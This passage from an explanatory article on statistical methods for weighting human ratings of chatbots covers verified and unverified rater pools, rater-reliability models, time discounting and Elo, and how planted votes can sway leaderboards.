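| Each person has one account | Extra votes from the same person | Carelessness, unusual tastes, groups that vote by agreement |
| Identity, such as age and country | Wrong shares of known groups, once the operator reweights them | Differences in taste within each group, carelessness |
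| Expertise | Factual mistakes that laypeople overlook | Differences between what experts and users want |
| Use of the product | Opinions from people who have never tried it | Missing opinions from people who gave up on it |
| A record of careful rating | Random clicks | Unusual tastes, mistakes that careful raters share |

These checks can be weaker than they look. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report that their program got past two commercial bot detectors to vote on Chatbot Arena. On 13 October 2024, it sent 100 queries and voted on the answers, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

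Raters whose identities have been verified can still give false answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2026) discusses "bogus respondents" in opt-in surveys, such as people who say yes to every question. If 5% of raters do this, a problem that 1% of users have had with a chatbot appears to affect 6%. Weighting raters by age or education can't correct this, because it assumes that the answers are accurate. The paper cites a Pew Research Center study in which some groups' answers in opt-in surveys remained far from government benchmarks after weighting. Simply deleting the bogus respondents can make the estimates worse.

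The Berkeley graduate students who rechecked Arena votes probably caught more factual errors than ordinary users did. But if the score is meant to measure which answers ordinary users like, then even a careful panel of experts is a biased sample.

Verification also changes who rates. Some people will refuse to show an identity document just to rate a chatbot, and their opinions may differ from those of people who agree. So verified raters can be more careful but less representative of the target population.

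### The best weight for an unverified pool

Suppose, though, that an operator has a small group of verified raters whose average is unbiased, perhaps because it recruited them as a representative panel. It also has a much larger unverified pool. Let $V$ be the verified average and $v$ its variance, and let $U$ be the unverified average, with variance $u$ and bias $b$. The operator gives the pool a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

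$$\hat\theta = wU + (1-w)V$$

If the two averages are independent, the mean squared error of this combined score is

$$w^2(u + b^2) + (1-w)^2 v$$

A larger $w$ increases the first term and reduces the second. The minimum is where the derivative, $2w(u+b^2) - 2(1-w)v$, equals zero:

$$w = \frac{v}{v + u + b^2}$$

If there are 200 verified and 20,000 unverified ratings, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then $v = 1/200 = 0.005$ and $u = 1/20{,}000 = 0.00005$. If the unverified average is 0.3 too high, $b^2$ is 0.09 and the unverified average gets a weight of $0.005/0.09505$, or about 5%. With a bias of 0.05, the weight is $0.005/0.00755$, or about 66%.

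| Bias of the pool | Best weight for the pool | Typical error of the combined score | Weight of one verified rating relative to one unverified rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.041 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.058 | 201 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.069 | 1,801 |

The verified ratings alone have a typical error of 0.071. If the 20,000 extra ratings have a bias of 0.3, they improve the score about as much as 11 more verified ratings would.

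The last column shows why no fixed multiplier for verified raters can be right. If both kinds of ratings have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and the pool holds $n_U$ of them, the best multiplier is

$$1 + \frac{n_U\, b^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Verified ratings should count for more as the pool of unverified ratings grows. At a bias of 0.1, a verified rating should count 21 times as much as an unverified one when the pool has 2,000 ratings, and 201 times as much when it has 20,000. If this multiplier stays fixed, each new batch of unverified ratings pulls the score further towards the pool's biased average.

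If an operator always counts each verified rating ten times, 20,000 unverified ratings still carry 91% of the weight when combined with 200 verified ones. If the unverified ratings have a bias of 0.3, the typical error of the combined rating is 0.27, almost four times that of the verified ratings alone.

How much the bias matters also depends on what is being estimated. Suppose that unverified raters score every model 0.3 too low. Their ratings should get about 5% of the weight when estimating how satisfied users are with one model, but 99% when estimating the difference between two models, because the bias cancels. An operator that publishes both satisfaction levels and a ranking may need different weights for each.

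### When the bias is unknown

The operator has to estimate the bias, and the obvious estimate is the difference between the two averages, $U - V$. With 200 verified ratings, this difference has a standard error of about 0.07, so a real bias of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from chance.

Using the estimate in the formula has a protective side effect. The combined score becomes the verified average plus a shift of

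$$\frac{v\,(U-V)}{v + u + (U-V)^2}$$

The unverified pool shifts the score only slightly if the two averages nearly agree or if they are far apart, because in the second case the pool gets very little weight. Whatever ratings it contains, the pool can shift the score by at most $v/(2\sqrt{v+u})$, which is 0.035 in the example, or about half the standard error of the verified average.

This protection gives up some accuracy when the pool happens to be unbiased. An operator that knows the pool is unbiased can reduce the typical error from 0.071 to 0.007, but one that has to estimate the bias from the same ratings can reduce it only to about 0.048 (a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors and a very large pool).

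*Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample* (Elliott and Haviland, 2007) concludes that combining the two kinds of sample is worthwhile only in limited circumstances. The bias remaining after any adjustment should be no more than 0.1 standard deviations, which is five percentage points for an evenly split yes/no question. The paper also recommends at least 1,000 to 10,000 trusted observations to estimate the bias, and thousands or tens of thousands of cheap ones. By that standard, 200 verified raters are too few to show how far a large pool can be trusted.

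Sinclair, Zhou and Gellar (2015), in *Exploration of Methods for Blending Unconventional Samples with Traditional Probability Samples*, simulated combining a random sample with an unrepresentative one, using data on about 33,000 people from a US health survey. In one version, they repeatedly drew 800 people at random and 5,000 from a pool that overrepresented groups such as young people and heavy internet users. They adjusted the estimates from both samples for traits such as age and internet use, then combined them using weights from Elliott and Haviland's method.

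For diabetes, the adjustment removed almost all of the pool's bias, and adding the pool reduced the typical error from 1.13 percentage points to 0.96. For asthma, a bias of about 4.5 points remained, and adding the pool raised the error from 1.13 to 1.20. The error rose because the bias had to be estimated. If the bias had been known exactly, the formula would have given the pool about 6% of the weight and lowered the error slightly.

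Combining a trusted sample with other data helps less when the trusted sample is large. Sen and Lahiri developed a combined estimate that also corrects for bogus answers, but it didn't always beat the trusted survey alone when that survey was large. They had to draw smaller samples from the trusted survey to show a case where the combination did better.

### Known-answer questions

So far, all unverified raters have received the same weight. An operator can also estimate each rater's reliability, most simply by mixing in questions it knows the answers to. For example, a rater might see two solutions to an arithmetic problem, one with an error the operator inserted.

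Twenty such questions separate good raters from poor ones fairly well. If the pass mark is 16, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 5% chance.

A few questions with known answers are a poor measure of small differences in accuracy between raters, since 18 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 70% to almost 100%. The test questions also have to be as hard as the real ones. The off-topic answers that Huang and colleagues used as attention checks, for example, were too easy to show whether voters would notice a subtle mistake. Questions of taste can't be used to test raters this way because they have no known answer.

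### How much weight should a reliable rater get?

For questions with a right answer, probability theory gives the weight exactly. If a rater is right with probability $p$, equally often for either answer, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of the answer they chose by $p/(1-p)$. Votes from raters who err independently multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and each vote has the weight

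$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of $\ln 9 = 2.20$. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. If two of the weaker raters choose A and the stronger one chooses B, the total is 0.81 for A and 2.20 for B. The odds for B are $9/(1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$, so B has an 80% chance of being correct if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A majority vote would have chosen A. Six of the weaker raters would have to agree to outweigh the stronger one.

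A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer. A rater with 20 correct answers out of 20 would get an infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the rater's record, which gives 21 out of 22 and a weight of 3.0.

### The Dawid-Skene model

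Known-answer questions take up raters' time, and operators can write only a limited number. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979 and first applied to patient records, instead estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. It requires several raters to judge the same outputs.

Say the question is whether an answer is factually correct. The truth $z_i$ about output $i$ is hidden: 1 if it is correct, 0 if it isn't. A share $\pi$ of all outputs is correct. Rater $j$ has a *sensitivity* $s_j$, the chance of saying "correct" about a correct output, and a *specificity* $t_j$, the chance of saying "incorrect" about an incorrect one. If raters err independently, the probability of all the ratings $y$ is

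$$\prod_i \; \sum_{z=0}^{1} P(z_i = z) \prod_{j} P(y_{ij} \mid z_i = z)$$

The model looks for the values of $\pi$, $s_j$ and $t_j$ that make this probability as large as possible. The usual procedure, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the raters:

1. For each output, take the share of raters who called it correct as a first guess at the probability that it is correct.
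2. Use these probabilities to estimate $\pi$ and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. An output with a probability of two thirds counts as two thirds of a correct output and one third of an incorrect one.
3. Recalculate the probability for each output from the raters' new error rates. On the log-odds scale, start from $\ln \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, add $\ln \frac{s_j}{1-t_j}$ for each rater who said "correct", and add $\ln \frac{1-s_j}{t_j}$ for each one who said "incorrect".
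4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose raters A, B and C judge whether each of the same 100 outputs is correct. All three agree on 50. A disagrees with the other two on 10, B on another 10, and C on the remaining 30. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of the outputs are correct and that each rater is as accurate on correct outputs as on incorrect ones.

| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | Chance that A and B are right when C disagrees |
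|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% | 93% |
| Final | 89% | 63% | 97% |

In the first round, each output on which C disagrees with A and B counts as two thirds of a success for A and for B, and one third for C. C disagrees so often that its estimated accuracy falls. A and B then look more likely to be right on those 30 outputs, which lowers C's estimate again. By the end, C's vote has about a quarter of the weight of A's.

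Measuring the two error rates separately is useful because a rater can look accurate without providing any information. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) gives the example of a rater with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity, who says "correct" 40% of the time whether or not the output is correct. In step 3, a "correct" rating from this person adds $\ln(0.4/0.4) = 0$.

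Arena's votes don't fit this model well because voters generally write their own prompts, so most pairs of answers have only one judge. To fix this, an operator would have to show the same pairs to several people, which would leave fewer votes for new prompts.

### Difficult outputs

The Dawid-Skene model gives a rater the same chance of a mistake on every output of a given kind. Han and colleagues add a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each output. In the simplest version, where a rater's ability is $\alpha_j$, the chance that the rater is right is

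$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time on outputs of difficulty 0 has an ability of 2.20. At difficulty 2, that rater is right 55% of the time, and a rater who is right 60% of the time at difficulty 0 is right 17% of the time. A fluent answer with a hidden mistake may be this difficult, so that most ordinary raters misjudge it and only the best have about an even chance of being right.

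Han and colleagues tested 18 versions of the model on two datasets. In the first, five dentists judged about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. The Dawid-Skene model predicted too many split votes. Only three versions reproduced the pattern of ratings, and all three included item difficulty. In the second, nearly 200 crowd workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. No version reproduced the votes per item well, and Dawid-Skene predicted held-out ratings slightly better than the version that added only item difficulty. Many of these workers rated only a few items, as do most visitors to a public leaderboard.

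### Severe raters

Another problem with star ratings is that some raters are harsher than others. A harsh rater may still rank outputs well, so it is better to estimate the harshness and subtract it than to lower that rater's weight.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, does this. It describes the odds that output $n$ gets a rating of $k$ instead of $k-1$ from rater $j$ on criterion $i$:

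$$\ln \frac{P_{k}}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the output's quality, $\delta_i$ is how demanding the criterion is, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. The thresholds $\tau_{jk}$ describe how the rater uses the scale, for example whether they avoid the highest and lowest grades. If a lenient rater chooses five stars over four 73% of the time, a rater one unit more severe does so 50% of the time.

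Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, from 1 to 7 on four criteria. When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate. One rater was unusually severe and kept to the middle of the scale.

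T5, which had learned from examples, had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human preferences scored higher than T5 and even the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its ratings from severe raters, which explains how it could rise.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the new ranking is uncertain. They couldn't estimate a version of the model that included all the sources, so they fitted it to each source separately. The ranking therefore compares scores from 19 fits, and those scores may not share a common scale. Many of the summaries also had only one rater.

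The method also requires overlap in what raters see. If harsh raters see only model A and lenient raters see only model B, no calculation can separate the raters' severity from the models' quality. Randomly assigning outputs to raters avoids most of this problem. So do pairwise votes, because a rater's severity applies to both outputs and cancels out.

### When most raters make the same mistake

Without known answers, all of these methods rely on agreement. In the example with A, B and C, accuracies of 11% for A and B and 37% for C explain the ratings exactly as well as 89% and 63% do. The second solution simply swaps "correct" and "incorrect" everywhere. Han and colleagues exclude it by requiring every rater to do better than chance. That is a reasonable assumption for most crowds, but they warn against it if some raters are adversarial, and they describe a majority of adversarial raters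 as an open problem. (Trusted ratings can help there, as a later section explains.)

Honest raters can cause the same failure. Suppose nine people judge 100 answers, seven by how convincing the answers sound and two by checking the facts. The groups agree on 70 answers and disagree on 30, and the two fact-checkers are always right. The Dawid-Skene model will estimate that the seven are almost perfect and that the fact-checkers are right 70% of the time. This wrong solution fits the data much better than the truth does, because it attributes errors to two raters instead of seven.

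The mistake comes from assuming that raters err independently. The model therefore counts seven people with the same blind spot as seven separate pieces of evidence. An analyst can sometimes notice this. Two independent raters who are each wrong on 30 of 100 outputs should be wrong together on about 9, but here the fact-checkers all differ from the majority on the same 30. The analyst can infer that one group shares a source of error, but not which group is right. A few known-answer questions about convincing but false outputs would settle that.

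On questions of taste, the methods can distort the score even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose that 60% of users like detailed answers and 40% like short ones. An accurate score would show that 60% prefer the more detailed model. A method that treats the majority's choice as the truth will rate the other 40% as unreliable and give their votes little or no weight, so the score will approach 100%.

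### Careless votes or honest disagreement?

Zhao and colleagues showed how hard it is to tell careless raters from careful ones who disagree. They asked four computer science undergraduates to compare chatbot answers to open-ended questions, judging qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately. They describe the students as committed to thoughtful work, and gave them clear guidelines and unlimited time. Even so, the students' agreement ranged from -0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed raters for disagreeing with others could have removed any of them.

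In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues tested how much careless votes matter. They took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced 10% of the votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th place to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed in 21st.

Random votes don't favour any model, so these moves were largely luck in a small dataset. For a model with 1,700 votes, about the average there, replacing a tenth of them at random typically shifts the score by around 4 points on Arena's scale, compared with an ordinary chance error of about 8 points. With 43,000 votes, the average per model on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, the shift would be less than 1 point. These rough calculations treat votes as independent and ignore ties. Random votes also narrow the gaps between models, and only that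 effect remains as the pool grows.

Votes cast to promote a particular model did more damage. Zhao and colleagues tested three models in turn, and each rose at least four places when 10% of its votes were planted. They also built a program to recognise a model's answers from the probabilities the model assigned to each word. It identified between 91% and 100% of the model's answers, and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of the others to it. A developer has access to those probabilities for its own model.

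Zhao and colleagues suggest judging voters by their overall ranking of the models instead of by single votes, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better. The method would work even if no two voters saw the same prompt. But it requires many votes per person, and most sessions on Arena are short. It can also penalise someone whose needs are better met by a different model.

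Operators can also check whether raters agree with themselves by showing them the same two answers again later, in the opposite order. Someone who prefers short answers will usually choose the short one both times, while someone who clicks at random will choose a different answer about half the time. This test doesn't penalize raters whose preferences are consistent but uncommon, although a script with a fixed preference also passes it.

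### Limiting unverified accounts at Tournesol

Tournesol is an open-source website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to say which deserve more recommendations. Its scoring pipeline, Solidago, decides how much to trust an account regardless of whether it votes with the majority. An account gets initial trust if its email address belongs to a domain where it is hard for one person to open many accounts. Trusted members can also vouch for others, which passes on part of their trust. Solidago limits how much trust anyone can pass on, so a ring of fake accounts gains little by vouching for one another.

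Trust then determines voting rights. Accounts without trust can still take part, but Solidago caps their combined influence on each video. The cap rises with the number of trusted contributors who have rated that video. For example, if the cap is two votes plus a tenth of the trusted votes, and there are 50 trusted votes, untrusted accounts share at most seven votes, about 12% of the total, whether there are 10 of them or 10,000.

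Solidago also uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to turn each contributor's comparisons into a separate set of video scores, then combines the scores across contributors. Someone who submits a thousand comparisons therefore doesn't get a thousand votes on a video. On Arena, by contrast, each valid vote enters the common pool directly.

Under the two-pool formula, with 50 trusted and 1,000 unverified ratings, the best weight for the unverified pool is 12% if its bias is about 0.38 standard deviations. If the unverified contributors are honest and typical, their ratings should get far more weight, and such a limit discards useful information. But the formula treats the bias as fixed, and someone who can create accounts freely can choose the bias and will make it large in whatever direction suits them. A fixed limit on the pool's total weight holds however many accounts they open, but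 it makes trusted accounts more valuable to an attacker.

A rater's email domain doesn't show whether they watch the videos attentively or resemble the wider public. Tournesol's limit protects the score from large numbers of unverified accounts, but the result still depends on the judgment and tastes of the volunteers it trusts.

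## Should recent ratings count for more?

An old rating can be out of date because the model has changed, because it is now compared with different models on different prompts, or because raters expect more than they used to. Giving old ratings less weight works well for only some of these changes.

### A new version under an old name

Companies often update a model without changing its name. Until late 2023, Arena counted all votes for OpenAI's GPT-4 together, although a June version had replaced the March one that summer. When Chiang and colleagues separated the two, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Users may have preferred the older version, but the gap could also have arisen because Arena's users changed over the summer or because the March version had never been compared with the models Arena added after June. Chiang and colleagues therefore put the March version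 back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

An operator that knows when a model changed should start a new score. Suppose it instead keeps one score in which old ratings lose half their weight with every 1,000 new ones. After 1,000 ratings of the new version, half of the score still comes from ratings of the old version, so a 49-point drop looks like a drop of about 25. Discounting old ratings is more useful when changes are small, frequent or unannounced. If a company adjusts its chatbot's instructions every week, no version collects enough ratings for its own score.

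### New competitors and new prompts

Stronger competitors lower a model's share of wins, but they don't necessarily lower its Bradley-Terry score, because the fit accounts for each opponent's strength. New competitors alone are therefore a weak reason to discount old votes.

Changes in the kinds of prompts people send are a better reason to give recent ratings more weight. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites an argument by Singh and colleagues that old comparisons stop representing a model's present performance as prompts shift and models retire. If the operator has recorded the type of each prompt, post-stratification, which reweights the votes to match the current mix of prompts, handles this better than discounting by age. For example, if coding makes up 20% of the votes in the pool but 40% of current use, reweighting still leaves an effective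 sample size of 80% of the pool. Discounting by age would lose information from old coding votes that are still useful. Discounting makes sense mainly when prompts change in ways that nobody has recorded.

### Rising expectations

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether raters change over time. They used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models, which were either dated versions or models with published weights. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

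The rise also appeared in individual voters over time, as far as network addresses can identify them. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Harder prompts could produce the same pattern. The rise persisted after controls for the prompts' language, difficulty and other features, but the data didn't include the prompt texts, so subtler changes in the prompts remain possible.

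The raters' preferences between models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Rising expectations are therefore a poor reason to discard old pairwise votes, as long as the operator scores only the choice between the two answers. If "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side, the gap between two unchanged models shrinks as those votes become more common. If there are no ordinary ties and the stronger model wins 64% of decisive votes, the increase in "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% would cut its lead from 84 points to 76.

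Thumbs and stars have no such protection. Discounting old ratings makes the score reflect today's standards, but it doesn't make scores from different years comparable. A company that watched only the overall share of "both are bad" votes on Arena would have seen no progress between May 2023 and August 2024. The share barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the average model at the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against the average model at the start.

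An operator can make periods comparable by keeping some unchanged models in the pool and subtracting the change in their ratings. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated how harsh the ratings were each month from pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting this estimate cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### The cost of a half-life

The most common way to discount old ratings is exponential decay. With a half-life of $h$ ratings, a rating that $k$ newer ones have followed gets the weight

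$$w_k = 2^{-k/h} = q^k, \qquad q = 2^{-1/h}$$

In a long pool, the weights add up to $1/(1-q)$ and their squares to $1/(1-q^2)$. The formula for the effective sample size then gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1-q^2}{(1-q)^2} = \frac{1+q}{1-q} \approx \frac{2h}{\ln 2} \approx 2.9\,h$$

With a half-life of 1,000 ratings, a pool of a million ratings is only as informative as about 2,900 equally weighted ones, and enlarging the pool to ten million doesn't change that. For two evenly matched models that meet only each other, the 95% interval for the gap between their scores is about ±13 points, compared with ±0.7 points if all million ratings counted equally.

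That loss matters little if the approval share already has a 5-point bias, since the typical error then rises only from 5.0 to 5.1 points. But discounting older ratings doesn't reduce the bias, because recent raters can be just as unrepresentative as earlier ones.

An operator can also set the half-life in days. With a half-life of 30 days, a product that gets 1,000 ratings a day has an $h$ of 30,000, while one that gets 10 a day has an $h$ of 300 and a much noisier score.

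### Lag and noise

A short half-life makes the score noisy, and a long one makes it lag behind the truth. Suppose approval changes steadily by $d$ per rating. The weighted average age of the ratings is about $h/\ln 2$, or $1.44\,h$, so the score lags by $1.44\,h\,d$. If single ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean squared error is

$$\left(\frac{h\,d}{\ln 2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 \ln 2}{2h}$$

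and it is smallest at

$$h = \ln 2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{2d}\right)^{2/3}$$

For example, if approval has fallen steadily from 60% to 50% over 100,000 ratings, the best half-life is about 2,750 ratings.

| Half-life in ratings | Lag, points | Noise, points | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2,750 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
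| No discounting | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

The half-life doesn't need to be exact here, since values of 1,000 and 2,750 give nearly the same error. If approval fell eight times as fast, the best half-life would be a quarter as long.

### Choosing the half-life from later ratings

In practice nobody knows $d$, but an operator can test several half-lives on past data. For each half-life, the operator fits the scores using only the ratings before a given week, predicts that week's ratings, and then repeats this for the next week. With pairwise votes, the fit minimises the Bradley-Terry sum with each vote's term multiplied by its weight, $\sum 2^{-k/h}(-\log p)$, where $p$ is again the probability given to the actual outcome. The best half-life gives the lowest average $-\log p$ on the predicted votes. These test votes must come later than the votes in the fit, because a random sample from the whole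 period would measure how well the scores describe the past rather than how well they predict later votes.

Football statisticians use the same decay formula. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) applies it to Bradley-Terry-type and other models. According to *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (2021), the best half-life over ten seasons of the English Premier League was 390 days. *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018* (2018) compared half-lives of about one to five years by how well they predicted international matches.

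The test needs a lot of data. If a model will win 66% of its next votes, an operator needs about 9,000 votes to show that a forecast of 66% beats one of 64%. The test also shows only which half-life best predicts the pool's votes, so it doesn't detect a lasting bias in who votes.

### Elo and the order of votes

Arena's first leaderboard discounted old votes automatically, because it used Elo. After each vote, Elo adjusts model A's rating by

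$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the win probability that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, show that each update is one step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting such models in small steps, based on a single vote. A Bradley-Terry fit uses the same terms but adds them up over all votes before settling on an answer, so their order doesn't matter.

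If two equally good models meet only each other, each vote leaves about $1 - 0.0029K$ of the previous gap between their ratings, so a vote's influence has a half-life of roughly $240/K$ further votes. With $K = 16$, a standard value for experienced chess players, the half-life is only 15 votes. The gap then has an effective sample size of about 43 and a standard error of about 53 points, however many votes the pool contains.

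*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim et al., 2023) measured the effect of vote order by simulating 1,000 votes between two models and shuffling them. When the better model won at least 60% of the votes, the ratings were stable. When it won close to 50%, the order could decide which model was rated higher, especially with a large $K$. In a simulation with three models and $K = 16$, one order put model C 20 points above model B, although B won 51% of the votes between them. Averaged over 100 shuffles, C was 18 points below B. Votes from real people showed the same pattern. Ratings were volatile for two versions of the Dolly model, which split their votes 51 to 49, but stable for two Flan models, which split theirs 64 to 36.

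Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging Elo ratings over at least 100 shuffles of the votes. Arena had used 1,000 before it switched to Bradley-Terry, and Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost the same ranking. This agreement is unsurprising because shuffling removes the extra weight Elo gives recent votes, along with the noise. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether giving recent votes more weight would have changed the ranking.

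Losing the preference for recent ratings is no disadvantage when the models don't change. Arena still describes an online version of its score, and used it in its RedTeam Arena project to rank models and players together. The online score adapts if the distribution of votes changes, but it never converges, even if there is a fixed true value.

### Restaurant ratings on Yelp

*Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2012) studies a case where quality does drift, using 134,730 Yelp reviews of 4,101 Seattle restaurants written between 2004 and 2010. A plain average can't distinguish a restaurant that got two stars one year and four the next from one with the opposite history.

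The model assumes that a restaurant's quality takes a random step each quarter. Each rating equals the current quality plus the reviewer's severity and random noise, and reviewers may also lean towards or away from earlier ratings. The typical quarterly step was 0.12 to 0.13 stars, compared with noise of 0.92 to 0.98 stars in a single rating. Dai and colleagues convert these steps into 0.49 to 0.54 stars a year, but that would require all four steps to go in the same direction. The model's steps are independent, so they typically add up to about half that.

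They then estimated current quality with a Kalman filter, which updates the estimate after each review and gives more weight to new reviews when quality changes quickly or ratings are precise. If reviews arrive regularly, this soon amounts to exponential decay. With one review a month, the figures above imply a half-life of about nine reviews, or nine months. With ten a month, it would be about 28 reviews, or less than three months. (These are rough calculations that ignore differences between reviewers.)

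Dai and colleagues considered two explanations for why ratings fell as restaurants got older: later reviewers were harsher, or the restaurants got worse. They could not tell which was true. If reviewers were harsher, then by the end of the data the plain average differed from the adjusted one by more than 0.15 stars for 41% of restaurants and by more than 0.25 stars for 19%. If restaurants got worse, those figures were 19% and 5%. The researchers also had no independent measure of quality, so these percentages show only how far the two averages disagree. The claim that the adjusted average is more accurate rests on the model and simulations. Drift and the downward trend explained most of the disagreement, while differences in precision between Yelp's "elite" reviewers and others mattered little.

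Simple moving averages over 6, 12 or 18 months were even further from the adjusted rating than the plain average was. Many restaurants had so few reviews that a short window discarded most of the information.

Some of this applies to AI. A chatbot that its company keeps adjusting is much like a restaurant with a changing kitchen, and if ratings are sparse, a smooth discount is safer than a short window. The quality of a dated model version doesn't drift. AI raters can also judge an old version again today, next to the new one, which Yelp's reviewers can't do with a restaurant. This helps distinguish harsher raters from a worse product, which Dai and colleagues were unable to do.

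### Preferences that drift during training

Companies also use ratings to train models, and must then decide whose preferences the next model should learn. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, replace the fixed Bradley-Terry strengths with ones that depend on time. At the current time $T$, they give a comparison from time $t$ the weight $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, which is again exponential decay. For example, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 gives a half-life of 13.5 time steps. They build these weights into direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate scoring model.

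The method clearly outperformed unweighted training when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. But Son and colleagues created the drift themselves, for example by switching from one automated judge to another partway through the data. Their experiments show that the method can follow a change, but not how quickly real raters' preferences change. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) describes a more general method that isn't specific to language models. It analyses comparisons that vary over time and groups the competitors into clusters.

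Evidence from Arena suggests some caution about giving older ratings less weight when training on raters' choices between two answers. On Arena, those choices changed much less than the share of "both are bad" votes.

### Why a burst of votes moves the score further

Discounting also makes a score easier to manipulate for a short time. In an equally weighted pool of $N$ ratings, $b$ planted ones get a share of $b/(N+b)$ of the total weight. With a half-life of $h$ ratings, a burst that has just ended gets

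$$1 - 2^{-b/h}$$

Suppose that 500,000 of a million honest raters approve of a product, and someone then adds 1,000 positive ratings. If all ratings count equally, approval rises from 50% to 50.05%. If a rating's weight halves with every 1,000 newer ratings, approval rises to 75%, because the planted ratings hold half the total weight. With the same discounting, 50 planted votes for the leader would widen a 100-point Elo lead by about 9 points, compared with about a hundredth of a point if all votes counted equally.

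The effect then halves with every 1,000 honest ratings that follow, whereas planted votes in an equally weighted pool always count in full. Dai and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated an unusually low rating as a restaurant's fifth review. Their adjusted average fell further than the plain average but recovered sooner. A company may want only a temporary effect in the week it launches a model.

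Setting the half-life in days protects only a little against a burst of dishonest ratings. At 1,000 honest ratings a day and a half-life of one day, a sudden burst of 1,000 dishonest ones still gets 41% of the weight. A longer half-life gives more protection, but the score then reflects real changes more slowly. An operator can also limit the total weight of any one day's ratings, but that means ignoring some honest ratings on busy days.

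## Should extreme ratings count for less?

The right weight for a one-star or five-star rating depends on why the person gave it, which an operator can't tell from a single rating. Anyone who wants to move an average will use the ends of the scale, which is a reason to give extreme ratings less weight. But a person may also give an extreme rating because a strong experience prompted them to rate at all, and some people give ones and fives out of habit.

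### Strong opinions and the choice to rate

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, and those with strong opinions are more likely to rate it.

| Stars | Share of users | Share of them who rate | Ratings | Share of the pool | Corrective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 100 | 13% | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 50 | 6% | 20 |
| 3 | 30% | 2% | 60 | 8% | 50 |
| 4 | 35% | 5% | 175 | 22% | 20 |
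| 5 | 20% | 20% | 400 | 51% | 5 |

The average opinion among users is 3.55 stars, but the pool averages 3.92, an error of 0.37. Using the median increases the error to a full star, because the median is 4 stars among users and 5 in the pool. Medians often protect against extreme values because they ignore how far away those values are, but the problem here is that there are too many extreme ratings.

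If the operator knows the response rates, it can weight each rating by the inverse of its group's rate. Each three-star rating then stands for 50 users and each five-star rating for 5, and the weighted mean is 3.55 again. This mean is about as precise as the mean of 785 randomly chosen users, because the heaviest weights fall on three-star ratings, which lie close to the mean. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives only half that number, which is too pessimistic in this case.

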